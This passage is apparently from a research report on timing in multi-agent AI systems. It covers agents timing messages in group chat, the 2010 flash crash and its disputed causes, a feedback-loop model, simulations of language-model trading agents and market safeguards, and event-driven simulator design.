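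The researchers ran 21 games of 7 to 12 players, with one agent in each game and 64 human participants overall. The agent sent an average of 4.28 messages per daytime phase, compared with 4.54 for a human player. The gaps between its messages were also similar to people's, and it won about as often. The message counts were similar partly because the scheduler's instructions steer the agent toward an average share.

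After each game, 59.6% of human players correctly named the agent, compared with the roughly 15% expected if they had guessed at random among the other players in an average game. People therefore detected the agent quite well, although *Time to Talk* presents the result as a sign that they struggled. They may have recognized it more by its wording than by its timing. Its messages averaged 10.7 words, compared with 4.2 for human players, and players rated its timing higher than its relevance or its likeness to a human.

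The agent can choose when to start a message, but it can't change or cancel that message in response to others that arrive while it is composing. The typing delay alone averages about 11 seconds, and in the opening of one game, players posted five messages in 8 seconds. The paper compares this with people who begin to type just as someone else posts, but a person can see the new message and delete the draft. One improvement the researchers suggest is to write the message first and then have the scheduler decide whether to send it. If the scheduler read the latest chat at that point, it could also catch outdated replies.

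Agents face a similar choice about when to check on a slow task. *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had models start simulated server tasks that took 35, 45 or 55 seconds on average and choose how long to wait before checking. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long waits and shortened them over twelve rounds, as the prompt had recommended. GPT-5.1 estimated the times well from the start. Qwen3-Next waited 60 seconds every time, which happened to work for these tasks.

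### Larger groups

Almost all of this evidence concerns one agent, or two that cooperate. The largest group of language-model agents is in *ROAR*, where four play a shooting game on a running clock. *ROAR* tested newer models than *GPTNT*, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the agents had to cooperate, all five models did worse on the running clock. When they competed, the clock could narrow the gap between strong and weak models, because the strong models' performance dropped more. *ROAR* also tried to improve cooperation by having one model control the whole team or by adding more elaborate reasoning, but the extra delay could cancel out the benefit.

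Four agents can still keep track of one another, but interruptions are harder to handle in larger groups. Suppose that each agent sends the others one message a minute on average, at random times, and takes 20 seconds to decide what to do. In a pair, an agent finishes deciding without receiving a new message 72% of the time. In a group of 31, an average of ten messages arrive during each decision, and the chance of receiving none is about 1 in 22,000. An agent in the larger group would almost never finish if it started again after every message, but if it could not be interrupted, nearly all its decisions would ignore something the others had already said.

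Agents in a large group therefore need to judge which messages are worth an interruption. A fixed list of priorities, like the one in the voice assistant, may not be enough, because the importance of a message depends on what the agent is deciding. None of these experiments tests such judgments in a large group of language models or shows whether the agents' mistakes would cancel out. Some might if each agent misses different news, but if a hundred agents read the same price and all act on it a minute later, they will all be wrong in the same direction.

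## Feedback loops and what a flash crash needs

If a hundred agents sell because the price has fallen, their sales push it down further, and the lower price may make them sell again. A feedback loop like this probably drove much of the flash crash in US share prices on May 6, 2010. The crash is a well-documented case of automated agents, though not language models, reacting to each other faster than people could step in.

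### May 6, 2010

Two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly investigated the crash. They released their findings on September 30, 2010, according to *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a CFTC page that lists the official reports. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives the sequence of events in an edited summary.

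Prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt. The crash centered on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a fund company later identified as Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. For an earlier order, the company had used a mix of manual trading and programs that considered price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

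High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very fast and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts. They accumulated about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 from 2:41 through 2:44. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. Other traders bought E-minis and sold matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

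From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, with few other buyers left, the fast traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. They traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds. Duffy (2010), the exchange's chairman, told the Senate that the price dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second. Offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level.

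At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilized and soon began to rise. The sell program kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51, and by 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

A second crisis, in individual shares, began at about 2:45. Prices were moving so sharply that many firms' trading systems had paused automatically, and a significant number of firms withdrew from the market. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies reached its low at 2:47, 9.16% below the previous day's close, according to the SEC. Some sell orders met only placeholder bids at absurd prices. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades.

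### Disputes about the cause

CME objected to blaming the sell program. In a statement quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. The second figure mostly reflects the program's target for its share of volume. Volume is also a poor measure of how much selling a market can absorb, because it counts a contract again each time fast traders pass it around.

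*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) instead compares the program's size with the number of contracts that short-term traders were willing to hold. Its data cover every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, labeled by account. Over those four days, the high-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts. Longer-term investors, along with traders who could sell matching shares elsewhere, therefore had to take most of the program's 75,000 contracts. This is good evidence that the program was large enough to matter.

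Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether the fast traders behaved unusually during the crash. They took the 16 most active accounts among those that bought and sold all day while holding little, and measured how these accounts' holdings moved with the price from second to second. This relationship didn't change significantly while prices fell, but it did for the market makers.

The fast traders may still have contributed to the crash, because they usually bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, at least over a few seconds. Trading this way can do more damage when there are few buyers. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that the fast traders didn't trigger the crash but made it worse. The statistics can't show how much worse, since they don't separate traders who push the price down from traders who correctly expect it to fall.

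In 2015, US authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, for contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them. He pleaded guilty to spoofing the following year. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his main program's orders made up 20 to 29% of all E-mini sell orders on the book before he canceled them at 2:40, a minute before the steep fall began.

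Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), whose paper is also called *The Flash Crash*, doubt that Sarao caused it. They analyzed the order book to the millisecond and found that sell orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices. They think the fund company's program and the nervous market are enough to explain the crash, though they can't rule out that some trading programs reacted to his orders.

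Traders who exploit price differences normally connect a large seller in one market with buyers in others. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) found suggestive evidence that these links broke down, leaving the seller with only local buyers. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the first stocks whose prices diverged between trading venues were also the first to crash. A breakdown in these links would fit the regulators' account and help explain why buyers were missing.

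The reason for the recovery is also uncertain. CME Group (2010) credits the five-second pause, which gave traders time to enter new orders. Aldrich and colleagues point to a fault in a public price feed. Reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterward. If traders had left because they couldn't trust the prices they saw, stale observations helped cause the crash. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, and the regulators didn't think data delays were the main factor.

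### The ingredients

These accounts disagree more about what started the fall than about how it grew. Five ingredients seem to matter:

- Agents react to the price, or to something that moves with it. The fast traders tended to sell as the price fell, and many small investors had standing orders to sell if it dropped below a set level. The fund company's program reacted to volume.
- Each reaction takes time. The delay was a fraction of a second for some traders and minutes for people who had to check what was happening. The fund company's program used the volume of the previous minute.
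- Many agents respond in similar ways. One firm's automatic pause has little effect on a market, but many pauses at once can remove most of the buyers.
- Buyers withdraw, so each further sale moves the price more.
- Intervention is slower than the loop. The exchange's pause lasted only five seconds but came more than four minutes into the steep fall. The circuit breakers meant to halt the whole market never triggered.

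A flash crash also needs a recovery. No news had justified such a large fall, so buyers had a reason to return once they trusted the market again.

### A minimal model

A simple model shows how these ingredients work together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of what happened in 2010. The price first falls by f percentage points. In each decision cycle, the last fall triggers selling that causes a new fall g times as large. After n rounds of reactions, the total fall is:

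f × (1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ)

With f = 1 and g = 1.2, the total fall is 2.2 points after one round and about 9.9 after five. The number of rounds before someone intervenes is the intervention time divided by the decision cycle. The table shows the total fall if someone intervenes after 60 seconds.

| Decision cycle | Rounds of reactions | Total fall if g = 1.2 | Total fall if g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
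| 60 seconds | 1 | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 12 seconds | 5 | 9.9 points | 3.7 points |
| 6 seconds | 10 | 32.2 points | 4.6 points |

Faster agents make the fall much deeper when g is above 1. When g is below 1, the total fall cannot exceed f/(1 − g), however fast the agents are. For g = 0.8, that limit is 5 points.

How far the price falls depends on how fast the agents act relative to whoever intervenes. If both become ten times as fast, the price falls just as far as before. An automatic halt triggered by the price removes this dependence if it acts within one decision cycle. With g = 1.2, a halt set at 5 points would stop the fall after three rounds, at 5.4 points, whether those rounds took a minute or a second. After the crash, the SEC approved a rule of this kind, which stops trading in a share for five minutes if its price has moved 10% within the previous five.

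The value of g combines how much agents sell when the price falls and how far each sale moves the price. Suppose agents sell 600 contracts for every point the price falls, and selling 1,000 contracts lowers it by one point. Then g is 0.6 and the fall dies out. If half the buyers leave, selling 500 contracts lowers the price by a point, and g doubles to 1.2 even though the sellers behave as before. This could explain why the fast traders' usual pattern had such different results in 2010.

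The E-mini's fall sped up from about 0.75% per minute between 2:41 and 2:44 to almost 7% per minute in the last 15 seconds. We would expect this if g was above 1, but new selling from outside the loop could also have caused it.

### Falls that are not flash crashes

In a slow panic, the same loop takes much longer. According to the Smith School (2014), margin calls caused massive selling in the crash of 1929. A margin call is a demand for cash from investors who bought shares with borrowed money, and those who can't meet it have to sell. Their sales lower prices, which leads to more margin calls.

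If each round takes a day and a rescue comes after five days, the price in the model falls as far as it would with 12-second rounds and a rescue after one minute. But people have days to understand the slow panic and agree on a response. A simulation with one turn per day could show the slow panic reasonably well.

The speed of selling may also affect how far prices fall. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) compared the price falls in several crashes with predictions based on the amount of selling. The falls in 1987 and 2010 were somewhat larger than predicted, possibly because the selling was too fast. The fall in 1929 was somewhat smaller, perhaps because the selling was slower or because markets were less closely connected.

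A price that falls because of true bad news may drop just as quickly, but it stays down. Xu, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *When Quotes Crumble*, studied how to tell such a fall from one caused by traders who temporarily withdraw their offers. The two look alike at first, and real market data doesn't reveal the cause, so they used a simulated market and controlled when a market maker withdrew. One of their tests divides the price change that remains after the episode by the largest change during it. This ratio would be close to 100% after true news. For Accenture's one-cent trade, a rough version is 0.47/39.97, or about 1%.

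But a recovery doesn't prove that a feedback loop caused the fall. In 2013, someone hacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. INSEAD Knowledge counts the fall that followed as a flash crash, but traders could have sold because they believed the report and bought again when they learned it was false, without reacting to each other.

Fast trading can also happen without a crash, as it would if g stayed below 1. Aldrich and colleagues compared May 6, 2010, with August 9, 2011, when CME handled more messages than on any earlier day. Both days were tense, and prices moved similarly during the same hour of the afternoon, but the sudden plunge and rebound happened only in 2010. A simulation that speeds up its agents without producing a crash may therefore still capture the effect of speed. The crash may be missing because the agents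 react too weakly to the price or because the buyers never leave.

### What the length of a turn does

Suppose a real market has g = 1.2, a decision cycle of 12 seconds and a supervisor who can halt trading after a minute. An initial one-point fall grows to 9.9 points before the supervisor acts. A simulation with one-minute turns can misrepresent this.

First, the designer may take each minute's price change from historical data or a formula. The agents see a normal price on one turn and a price 9.9 points lower on the next. They see the cascade as a single shock, which they can't easily distinguish from bad news. They have no chance to buy after the second round or to notice that their own selling is making the fall worse. Longer turns can hide even more. As Aldrich and colleagues point out, someone who saw only the opening and closing prices on May 6, 2010, wouldn't know that a crash had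 happened.

Second, the designer may let every trader react once per turn before the supervisor reviews the market. The supervisor sees a fall of 2.2 points and halts trading. The market seems safe only because the rules allow one round of reactions before each review, when the real market would have had five. The simulation would give the same result if the traders took a millisecond to react.

The exchange's safeguard, a five-second pause in trading, worked much like a turn. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction before continuous trading resumed. If this pause helped stop the crash, a simulation that pauses after every round of decisions has a similar safeguard built in.

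But turn-based simulations can still produce cascades. If each turn represents 12 seconds and the supervisor can act only after the fifth turn, the price falls 9.9 points, as in the real market. Simultaneous turns might even exaggerate a crash, because all agents see the same price and sell together. With more varied timing, some agents might see the lower price early enough to buy.

To reproduce the cascade, a turn should therefore be no longer than the decision cycle of the fastest agents that matter to the loop, and intervention should take a realistic number of turns. This is awkward when agents' speeds differ greatly. If the fastest traders react every tenth of a second and a human supervisor needs five minutes, the simulation must run 3,000 turns before the supervisor's first decision, and slower agents do nothing in most of them. An event-driven simulation can skip an agent's idle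 turns.

The model takes g as given, so only experiments with language-model traders can show whether they would sell strongly enough, or withdraw often enough, to push g above 1.

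## A simulated stock market with the agents' decision speed varied

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three language models trade. They then put up to 800 agents with the same trading habits into a simulated stock market and varied how often the agents made decisions.

They began by rating 15 published designs for trading agents. In the most widely used one, TradingAgents, models acting as analysts, researchers, traders and risk managers debate each trade. Its fastest configuration took a median of more than 240 seconds to reach a decision, so they gave the simulated agents a decision cycle of 240 seconds.

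### What three models do with bad news and falling prices

The models were gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) and gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini). Each answered 108 market snapshots three times. A snapshot gave a stock's recent prices and a position of 300 shares, and the model had to buy, sell or hold. The snapshots covered every combination of nine price changes over the past five minutes (from −6% to +6%), three stocks, two kinds of position (just bought, or already down 3%), and whether a headline was shown. The headline was an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

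DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case with the headline, and Luna sold in 77%. They nearly always sold the whole position.

Without the headline, the models behaved very differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold after large falls if its position was already losing money, and did so in 89% of cases after a 6% fall. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just bought its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money. In the minimal model of a crash, g measures how much more selling each fall triggers. These answers suggest that, without news, g is zero for Luna and can be substantial for DeepSeek.

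Wang and Saxena also showed the models four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything after the fake press release of 2000 about the technology company Emulex, which had wiped out $2.2 billion of the company's market value in 16 minutes. After the false Associated Press tweet of 2013, DeepSeek and Gemini almost always sold, while Luna almost always held and usually explained that the news needed confirmation.

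Gemini sold in 96% of cases when the tweet used "the President", but in only 28% when it used Barack Obama's name, as the original did. In most of the cases where it didn't sell on the original, Gemini recognized the hoax. A simulation that replays a famous event may therefore test a model's memory more than its judgment.

### One stock and patient buyers

The simulated market trades one stock for an hour, in steps of one second. The stock is always worth $100, so any lower price is a mistake that the market should correct. In each step, the price changes as follows:

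price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise

The price impact, λ, starts at $0.0004 per share, so an agent that sells 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. If the price has swung widely over the past minute, λ rises to as much as five times its starting value, to reflect how buyers became scarce in 2010.

Value traders follow a fixed rule that pulls the price back toward $100. They buy 80 shares per second for every dollar the price is below $100, and sell at the same rate for every dollar above it. If the other traders steadily sell S shares per second, the price therefore settles about S/80 dollars below $100, where the value traders buy as many shares as the others sell.

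Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks hits the market:

| Shock | What happens | Largest fall without agents |
|---|---|---|
| False headline | Each agent has a 14 in 15 chance of seeing it | 0.1% |
| Sell program | A large investor sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes | 2.6% |
| Outside crash | A large investor sells 220,000 shares in five minutes | 9.2% |

The S/80 rule gives 2.5% for the sell program and 9.2% for the outside crash, so it describes this market well.

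Each agent starts with 300 shares and trades according to the probabilities measured in the snapshots. The agents' clocks are staggered, so one or two of the 400 agents act in a typical second. Wang and Saxena count any fall to at least 5% below $100 as a flash crash. They ran the main settings 50 times each and most of the variations, including the speed variations, 30 times each.

### Why cycles of different lengths soften the crash

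The false headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and all runs with 300 or more. In a typical run with 400 agents, nothing happened for the first four minutes after the headline, because the agents were still deciding. Then the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes.

Together, 400 agents hold 120,000 shares, as many as the sell program sells. The agents lower the price by 9.6%, compared with 2.6% for the program, mainly because they sell within one four-minute cycle instead of over ten minutes.

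Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own cycle length, drawn at random between 60 and 600 seconds. With 400 agents, the crash mostly disappeared, and the headline caused it in only four of 30 runs (13%). With 600 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 97% of runs.

Varying the agents' decision speed spreads the orders over a much longer period. If a decision takes a full cycle, an agent with a 60-second cycle sells one to two minutes after the headline, and an agent with a 600-second cycle sells ten to twenty minutes after it. When all cycles last 240 seconds, all agents sell four to eight minutes after the headline.

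A rough calculation gives the rate of selling. Each agent sells an average of 280 shares because of the headline (300 × 14/15). If N agents share a cycle of T seconds, they sell 280N/T shares per second. If their cycles are spread evenly from 60 to 600 seconds, the agents who sell t seconds after the headline are those with cycles between t/2 and t, and sales peak at 280N × ln 2/540 shares per second. The table compares these rates with the simulated results for DeepSeek.

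| Agents and cycles | Shares sold per second at the busiest time | Runs with a flash crash |
|---|---|---|
| 100 agents, 240 seconds | 117 | 2% |
| 400 agents, 60 to 600 seconds | 144 | 13% |
| 150 agents, 240 seconds | 175 | 30% |
| 600 agents, 60 to 600 seconds | 216 | 97% |
| 200 agents, 240 seconds | 233 | 92% |
| 400 agents, 240 seconds | 467 | 100% |

The more shares the agents sell per second, the more often the market crashes. The one small exception is the setting with 600 agents, possibly because its busiest period lasts eight minutes instead of four.

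The comparison changes both how much the agents' cycles vary and how fast the agents are overall, because the varied cycles average a slower 330 seconds. But by the same calculation, if all 400 agents had a 330-second cycle, they would still sell about 339 shares per second, well above the rate at which nearly every run crashed. The variation between agents therefore seems to matter much more than the slower average.

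At 467 shares per second, the S/80 rule predicts a fall of 5.8%, but the price fell 9.6%. The fall is larger because several agents sometimes sell within a few seconds of each other in the same cycle, and the wider price swings then raise the impact of the next sale. With 200 agents, splitting each agent's sale into two orders over one cycle reduced the share of runs that crashed from about 90% to between 13% and 17%. With four orders, none crashed. With 400 or more agents, every run crashed even when the agents split their orders.

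Wang and Saxena didn't test simultaneous turns, but under their price rule, 400 agents selling their 112,000 shares in the same second after the headline would lower the price by about $45. Simultaneous turns would therefore greatly exaggerate this crash. The staggered clock removes most of that error, and varied cycles reduce the crash further.

### Why faster agents make an outside crash worse

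Next, all the agents shared a shorter cycle. The table shows the average largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. Its last column is a rough estimate for the outside crash, using the S/80 rule and assuming every agent sells its 300 shares within one cycle while the large investor is selling.

| Decision cycle | Sell program | Outside crash | Estimate for the outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
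| 240 seconds | 6.6% | 17.3% | 15.4% |
| 120 seconds | 13.6% | 24.6% | 21.7% |
| 60 seconds | 24.2% | 35.9% | 34.2% |

Wang and Saxena explain that when agents decide faster, the market absorbs less of their selling before they decide again. In the outside crash, the large investor sells for five minutes. An agent with a 240-second cycle can finish only one or two decisions in that time, while an agent with a 60-second cycle can finish about five. If the faster agent holds at first, it soon decides again at a lower price and with a larger loss, which make DeepSeek more likely to sell.

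The estimate is close to the simulated falls, although it includes no repeated reactions. Much of the extra depth in the outside crash may therefore come from the same sales happening in less time. The large investor's selling alone is enough to make most DeepSeek agents sell.

The sell program gives better evidence of a feedback loop. The price falls by only 2.6% with the program alone, but by 24.2% with agents who decide every minute, probably because early sales make other agents sell too. Luna agents, who ignore price changes, do not amplify either shock. Unlike the sellers in the minimal model, the agents in this market run out of shares, which limits how far the loop can go.

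The size of the effect also depends on how much the value traders buy. With 400 agents on the standard cycle, the outside crash deepened from 17.3% to 31.6% when the value traders bought half as much per dollar of mispricing, and shrank to 8.6% when they bought twice as much.

The agents' habits come from only nine answers per market state, so Wang and Saxena repeatedly redrew those answers at random to test how much chance affected the results. On the standard cycle, the outside crash with 400 DeepSeek agents was between 15.8% and 18.1% in most redrawn versions. Other results varied more; for example, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the sell program into a flash crash ranged from 0 to 100%.

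### A check with live model calls

Agents that follow a table of measured answers might behave differently from a model that responds to the crash as it happens. Wang and Saxena therefore had Luna make a separate decision for each agent during the ten minutes after the headline, using the current simulated prices. This took 10,003 calls. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, and with 400 it crashed in all five. The numbers of crashes were the same when the agents followed the table.

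This supports the result for the headline, but Luna was the least informative model for testing the feedback loop, because it doesn't sell when prices fall without news. Nobody has checked with live calls whether DeepSeek would keep selling during a crash that its own sales had deepened. The check also used the standard cycle, so the results for faster agents come only from the table of answers.

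### Freezes, limits and pauses

Wang and Saxena then tested rules that act without consulting the model:

- An automatic freeze stops all new orders from the agents for ten minutes if the price falls unusually sharply within a minute.
- Hard limits prevent an agent from holding more than 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost more than 3% of a full position.
- A second-source rule lets an agent act on a headline only if another source confirms it.

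They compared these with Limit Up-Limit Down, the rule that pauses trading in individual US stocks. The table shows the average largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents on the standard cycle.

| Rule | False headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
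| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The freeze works well because the agents' orders arrive over several minutes, so the first few sales trigger it and it blocks the rest. Together with the hard limits, the freeze also kept the outside crash at 9.2% when the agents decided every 60 seconds.

The freeze sometimes stops trading unnecessarily. In an hour without a shock, it halted trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. A less sensitive trigger reduced these unnecessary halts to 0.2 and 1.5 while still preventing most of the extra fall.

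The hard limits act too late to prevent some crashes triggered by headlines, because agents sell on the news before they have lost any money. The market still crashed in 6% of runs with 400 agents.

A rule outside the model can prevent a crash or cause one, depending on what it does when it triggers. The limits halt an agent instead of selling its shares. Many investors use a stop-loss, an order that sells automatically once the price falls to a set level. When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first automatic sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, and those agents' sales triggered still more. A stop-loss doesn't wait for the model's next decision, so this loop is much faster than the original one, which takes minutes. The freeze didn't help, because stop-loss orders bypassed it.

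### Why the exchange pause never started

After the headline, the exchange pause didn't start in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The rule behind the pause forbids trades more than a certain percentage away from a reference price, and this simulation used 5%. The reference price is the average over the past five minutes, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. If the price reaches the limit and stays there for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes, according to the LULD Plan's official site.

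The agents' orders arrive over about four minutes, so the average falls along with the price. Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. The average over the past five minutes is then $96.80, and the limit is 5% below that, at $91.96, so the price has fallen 8% without reaching the limit. If the price had fallen by the same amount in one second, the average would still have been about $100, and the price would have hit the limit immediately, at about $95.

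In the outside crash, which is faster and deeper, trading paused about twice per run. The pauses reduced the fall with 400 agents from 17.3% to 12.9% but didn't bring it back to 9.2%. A pause designed for sudden price jumps can therefore fail to trigger during a crash that unfolds at the speed of slow language-model agents. A simulation with one turn per five minutes wouldn't show the difference.

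### How far the results apply

The number of agents needed for a crash grew roughly in proportion to the size of the market. A market five times as deep crashed in every run with 1,500 agents, equal to about 1% of the number of agent-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. But those 1,500 would all have to trade the same stock and react in the same way.

Less similar agents make a crash harder to start. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents five investor personas, such as a retiree or a day trader, 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in only 4% of headline runs, though 400 still crashed it every time. But the agents told to follow price trends sold when prices fell. As a result, 400 Luna agents turned the sell program into a crash in every run, which they had never done without personas.

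The simulated market has no order book, so agents can't wait in a queue and market makers can't cancel an offer just before someone accepts it. It counts all orders within a second together, so no agent gains by being a fraction of a second faster. The simulation therefore can't reproduce the 14 seconds of the 2010 flash crash when fast traders passed contracts back and forth. These limits matter little for agents that each take minutes to decide, but in a real market, much faster traders could also react to the agents' sales.

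The value traders are also too reliable. They always know what the stock is worth and never stop buying, so the price recovers automatically. The changing price impact imitates thinner trading, but no value trader leaves the market the way many buyers did in 2010. Real crashes could therefore be deeper or last longer than those in the simulation.

The agents are also minimal, with no memory of earlier trades and a single prompt in place of the debate that makes TradingAgents slow. A second set of questions used a more elaborate prompt, with analysts' summaries and a risk manager's advice, and produced mostly the same sales after bad news. Agents on a 60-second cycle kept the same habits as agents on a 240-second cycle, but in practice a company might get faster decisions by using a smaller model or less reasoning, which could change what the agent decides.

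### A finer clock without live models

Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, simulated a Bitcoin futures market with a much finer clock, which advances in steps of a tenth of a second. The market has 100 agents of four types: market makers, momentum traders who follow the trend, contrarians who buy after deep falls, and noise traders who act at random. Agents become active at random moments, more often when trading is busy.

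Before the simulation starts, the language model, Mistral-7B, reads summaries of real crashes and suggests how each type of trader would behave, such as how large its orders would be and how often it would cancel them. The researchers remove implausible suggestions and turn the rest into probability distributions, from which each agent draws its settings. The agents then trade by fixed rules, and the model makes no trades itself.

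In 500 runs, the market crashed 17.6% of the time with settings suggested by the model, 15.2% with settings from earlier research, and 0.8% with settings drawn from broad ranges. The model was therefore a reasonable source of settings, though its settings led to crashes only slightly more often than those from earlier research.

Market makers drive these crashes by leaving once prices become too volatile, which the value traders in the other simulation don't do. Pham and colleagues also report that reducing "leverage" would lower the predicted crash rate from 17.6% to 13.6%. But they calculate leverage from how quickly the price moves and accelerates, not from how much traders have borrowed. The result may mean little more than that crashes are rarer when prices move less violently beforehand.

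The crash rates of the two simulations aren't comparable, because Pham and colleagues count a fall of 1.93% within one second as a crash, which is far faster than the typical headline crash among slow agents. Their simulated crashes are also milder than real ones. By one measure of how often extreme price changes occur, the simulated market fell short of the real crash data by a factor of 295. They attribute this partly to the agents acting independently and never changing strategy, which keeps the agents from copying each other or panicking together.

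No model makes decisions during a run, so generation latency has no effect. In this market, a model that responds in a quarter of a second would take two or three steps per decision, and one that needs 19 seconds would take 190. The short time steps make fast trading visible, but the simulation can't show how slow language-model traders would perform.

### An order book in rounds

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) uses live models but coarser time steps. Eight GPT-4o agents, including market makers, speculators and optimists, trade a stock over 15 to 20 rounds. The order book carries over between rounds, so unfilled orders stay available.

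Lopez-Lira explains that the models are too slow for real-time trading. The program therefore collects the agents' orders in each round and shuffles them before matching buyers with sellers. This is fair to the agents, but it prevents them from competing on speed.

The rounds also seem to represent long periods, since cash earns 5% interest per round, a normal rate for a year but far too high for a minute. The stock is worth $28. When its price started at $14, it rose toward that value, but when it started at $56, it stayed far too high for all 15 rounds. This is useful evidence about slow bubbles, but not about crashes that last minutes. Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar models might react in the same way and destabilize a market. The sales after the false headline later confirmed this.

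*Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) describes a simulated market with 15 agents from three model families, run for 25 sequential rounds. The agents act in random order within each round, so later ones can see the effects of earlier trades and react to them. In one test, a more explanatory version of a layoff announcement raised the Mistral agents' trading rate from 14% to 74.7% of opportunities. The other two families traded somewhat less.

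However, this market couldn't crash, because the program's standing offers were so large that the price always stayed between $99.50 and $100. The experiment shows that the wording of news can change which models trade, but it doesn't show how their trades would affect a fragile market.

None of these simulations combines live models, realistic decision times and a working order book. Wang and Saxena suggest fitting ABIDES, an existing market simulator, to a real stock's order book to find out how many agents would crash the stock.

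## How to build an event-driven simulation of language-model agents

ABIDES, the market simulator that Wang and Saxena recommend, is event-driven. Event-driven simulation suits language models because the designer can give a slow model a realistic decision time, whatever the speed of the computers that run the simulation.

### The event queue

Every event has a time, a recipient and some content, such as a message. The program stores the events in a queue sorted by time and repeats four steps:

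1. Take the earliest event out of the queue.
2. Set the clock to the time of that event.
3. Run the event's handler, the piece of code that works out what the event changes.
4. Add any resulting events to the queue, each with its own time.

The simulation ends when the queue is empty or the clock reaches a set limit. Agents do nothing until an event reaches them. To act later, an agent sends itself a wake-up message, according to *ABIDES-Gym* (2021), which adapts the simulator for training agents.

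*ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) also gives each agent its own clock. After an agent handles an event, the program moves that agent's clock forward by a computation delay, which represents its thinking time. Any message the agent sends leaves after this delay and arrives after a further network delay, which can differ for every pair of agents. If an event is due while its agent is still busy, the program puts the event back in the queue until the agent is free.

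A language model fits easily into this design. The handler calls the model, and the whole simulation waits for the reply. The program then adds the computation delay before the reply takes effect, so other agents' events can happen in between and make the information behind the reply stale, as they could on a running clock.

### Eight events with two agents

Suppose a shop lists its last generator, and agents A and B both want it. A takes 4 seconds to decide and B takes 10. Messages take 1 second to arrive.

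| Time (seconds) | Event | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The listing reaches A and B | Schedules A's decision for 4 and B's for 10 |
| 4 | A decides to buy | Schedules the arrival of A's order for 5 |
| 5 | A's order reaches the shop | Sells A the generator and schedules a notice to B for 6 |
| 6 | The notice reaches B, which is still deciding | Cancels B's decision and schedules a new one for 16 |
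| 10 | B's canceled decision comes up | Discards it |
| 16 | B decides to ask A to rent out the generator | Schedules the arrival of the request for 17 |
| 17 | The request reaches A | Schedules A's decision for 21 |
| 21 | A agrees | Schedules the arrival of A's answer for 22 |

The original ABIDES doesn't allow interruptions like the cancellation at 6 seconds. It would hold the notice until B was free at 10 seconds, so B's useless order would reach the shop at 11, and B's request to rent would be ready at 20 instead of 16.

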